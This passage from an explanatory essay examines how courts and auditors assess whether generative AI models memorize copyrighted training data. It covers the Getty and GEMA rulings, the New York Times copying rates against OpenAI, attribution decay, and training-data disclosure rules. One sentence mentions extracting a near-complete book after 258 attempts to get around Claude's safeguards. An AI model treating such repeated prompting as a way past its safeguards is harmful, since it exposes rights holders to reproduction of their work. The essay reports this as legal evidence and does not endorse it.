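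| Membership test | Probabilities or parameters, and comparison items | The item or a copy was probably there | Little for items seen only a few times |
| Removal test | The data, the training program and a lot of computing | The output depended on what was removed | The output didn't depend on it alone |
| Records | The developer's files | The item was there, with its source and number of copies | The item was absent, if the record is complete |

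### Evidence in two courtrooms

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled on whether a trained model contains copies of the works in its training data. They gave opposite answers, partly because they had very different evidence.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training after the evidence at trial, and the parties accepted that the training hadn't taken place in the UK. Getty also dropped its claim about outputs. Its remaining copyright argument was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK.

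In the UK judgment *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), both sides' experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of training images. They presumed that the main cause was duplication, through repeated files or too many passes over the data, together with unusual patterns ("outliers") that the network can't easily combine with others. The experiments suggest a similar explanation.

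Getty offered no evidence that the model had memorized any of its own pictures, and didn't argue that the parameters contained them. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that something that has never contained a copy can't be an infringing copy, so Getty lost on this point.

She also accepted evidence that the model couldn't store its training data, because LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes and the model file only 3.44 gigabytes. The model can't hold all the pictures, but this difference in size doesn't rule out its holding some of them. LAION-5B has almost six billion pictures, averaging about 40 kilobytes each, so a file the size of the model could hold more than 80,000 of them. Most of the parameters are needed for other things, but Carlini and colleagues' 107 pictures would take up very little of that space.

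Getty did have one kind of output evidence. Prompts as loose as "Obama, news photo" returned distorted pictures with Getty-style watermarks, and the judge found that some of these watermarks infringed Getty's trade marks. The watermark works like a template, since it stays roughly the same while the picture behind it changes. It is good evidence that many Getty pictures were in the training data, but it can't identify any particular photograph.

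In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright question, which she called "both novel and important". She also had the order state that Getty had abandoned its other copyright claims, so that nobody could later say the court had decided them. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in 2026, in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, that the case was going before the Court of Appeal that week.

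The German music collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". GEMA had simply asked ChatGPT for them. As Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the court compared the answers with the originals and concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics, without needing to know what training data OpenAI had used.

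The inference was safe in this case. According to Conventus Law's *Germany*, a lawyer's account of the ruling, both sides agreed that the lyrics had been used in training, and the court found them too long and complex to have been reproduced by coincidence. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT's answers vary, but they varied mostly in the remarks before and after the lyrics. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording but can still play the song.

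Someone who asks for the chorus of "Atemlos" wants that chorus, so these were not collapsed prompts. A correct response to a request like this is still good evidence of memorization, but it can't show which of many web pages the model learned the lyrics from.

How an auditor gets the output can matter legally too. The court held OpenAI responsible because GEMA had used simple prompts, but said that control could pass to the user if the user "provoked" the output. The near-complete book that took 258 attempts to get around Claude's safeguards might therefore be treated differently from a song that ChatGPT recites on request, even if both are equally strong evidence of memorization.

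GEMA won a second case on July 31, 2026, against the music generator Suno over six songs. The evidence in this case included Suno's admission, reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026), that it had used "Forever Young", among other songs, during development. Neither GEMA ruling was final at that point, and the one against OpenAI was under appeal. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must also pay damages, though *KI-Urteil* describes that question as not finally settled.

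The Munich court saw no need to refer the OpenAI case to the EU's highest court, partly because a Hungarian case already there would clarify the law. An adviser to the EU court has since suggested, in a non-binding opinion, that Google could be liable when its chatbot Gemini gives infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

### When a model counts as containing a copy

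The two rulings contradict each other less than they seem to, since GEMA presented copied works to the court and Getty didn't. But there is also a real disagreement about what it means for a model to contain something. Cooper and Grimmelmann treat a memorized item as present in the parameters even if no prompt ever makes the model output it.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to take a narrower view and, under current copyright law, probably treat a model as containing a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find this unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. They counted more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and infringement, but no US court had yet decided whether a model is itself a copy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases but had no clients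 as of July 2026.

Under this test, the person in Yarkoni and colleagues' T-shirt photograph is in Stable Diffusion, because an ordinary product phrase reproduces the picture. A picture that reappears only when researchers adjust the model's internal numbers probably isn't in the model by this test, though the model has stored both. The answer also depends on the tools available, so a picture that is hard to extract today could become easy to extract later without any change to the model.

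An audit can measure how easily a model reproduces a text, but someone has to choose how easy is enough to count as memorization, because the mathematics doesn't provide a threshold. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, could reproduce much of one *Harry Potter* novel on half its tries but only fragments of other novels. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) similarly finds considerable conceptual confusion about how memorization in a model relates to copying in law, even though courts have relied on the technical research.

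### Twenty-four copies in twenty million conversations

The largest American dispute is a set of cases against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York that began in 2023 with lawsuits by authors and *The New York Times*. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. On November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, and the question was still open, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

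Both sides have measured how often ChatGPT copies news articles. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million conversations and found 24 cases of verbatim copying, a rate of 0.00012%. OpenAI relied on this figure again in an October brief, summarized in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Rijo reports that an expert for the *Times* found nearly the same rate, 0.00011%, and that the longest copied passages in the two sides' results were only 29 and 43 words.

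The sides disagree more about what this number means than about the number itself. It is a reasonable estimate of how often users see copied articles, which matters for harm to the publishers. At the same rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copies. But it gives almost no indication of how much of the publishers' work the model has stored, because few of the 20 million conversations are likely to have been about those articles. The logs also reflect any refusals or filters that OpenAI had in place.

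Other tests targeted the articles directly. One set of prompts covering 710 of the works produced more than 68,000 outputs, none with any copying. The publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts, some on models unavailable to the public. They got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each.

These figures are a better guide to what the models stored, but the pruned pictures show that they are still a lower limit. They also can't be averaged with the conversation figure, which is a share of conversations rather than of works. A model that had memorized a hundred articles completely could have a tiny rate per conversation and a noticeable rate per work.

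### Opposing readings of attribution decay

Courts may soon also hear about attribution decay, the finding that removing any one source matters less as the training set grows. David Gifford told MIT that the models are creative and produce brand new outputs. He thinks that if an output has nothing to do with any individual piece of training data, that matters for fair use, whether the output can have its own copyright, and how authors get paid. Zheng Dai similarly told Semafor, in *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026), that "we might have to rethink what intellectual property means".

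Even with this result, Gifford thinks companies that want to claim their outputs aren't derivative should revise their models so that they can show it, for example with a design that lets them switch off every part trained on a given work.

If attribution worked, it would show whether an output resembles a protected work because of copying or by coincidence. James Grimmelmann, Cooper's coauthor, takes the study as a reason to think that attribution will fail for the models that matter and that courts will have to find other ways to assess copying. The Munich court did this by comparing lyrics with outputs and ruling out chance.

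Gifford's reading fits new pictures much better than copied ones. The leave-one-out test can give the same result for a new picture of a dog as for a copy of a stock photograph that appears 900 times in the training data. The reading also doesn't address the publishers' main complaint, which is about the copies developers make to train their models, whatever the outputs look like.

Another objection is that a developer can weaken each owner's claim by taking more work. A developer that trains on one illustrator's work depends on that illustrator, and a removal test would show it. If the developer trains on the work of a million illustrators, removing any one of them may make no difference, although removing all of them would leave no model. This is a strong objection to using single removals to decide who deserves payment. It is a weaker objection to the finding itself, since Dai and Gifford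 measured individual sources and don't claim that the sources are dispensable as a group. Group payments, like those that collecting societies such as GEMA already arrange for songwriters, would avoid the problem because they don't require tracing an output to one person.

All of this evidence also comes from diffusion models. It is still unknown whether the same decay occurs in language models, which are at the center of the New York cases.

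### What disclosure rules would reveal

Disclosure rules could give outsiders some of the access they lack. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market before the rule took effect.

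Under the European Commission's template for training-data summaries, companies name large public datasets and describe their other sources. For material scraped from the web, they list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken, and smaller companies can list fewer. Companies don't have to name individual works.

That list of domains would help an auditor decide where to look. Yarkoni and colleagues had to guess which print-on-demand shops were in Stable Diffusion's training data, and the list could have confirmed some of their guesses. But it has no captions or duplicate counts, so it can't show whether an item is isolated or repeated. A hobbyist's website with a lone accordion photograph would probably fall outside the top 10%. Hundreds of small shops using the same stock photograph could also be missing, even if the photograph occurred 900 times.

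California's AB 412, as it stood in 2025, would go further by requiring developers to document the copyrighted works they knew they had used in training and to answer owners who asked about their own work. The state Assembly passed it that year, and the Senate postponed considering it until 2026. Opponents such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that no complete register of copyrighted works and their owners exists, so small developers couldn't realistically comply and the largest companies would benefit.

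A right to ask whether a photograph is in the training data would help the owner of an isolated one, who could find out without having to make the model reproduce it. It would be less useful for a repeated photograph, because the owner still couldn't predict which prompts would return it without knowing the number of copies and their captions. Someone who finds a copied picture but doesn't know who owns it couldn't ask the owner to make the request.
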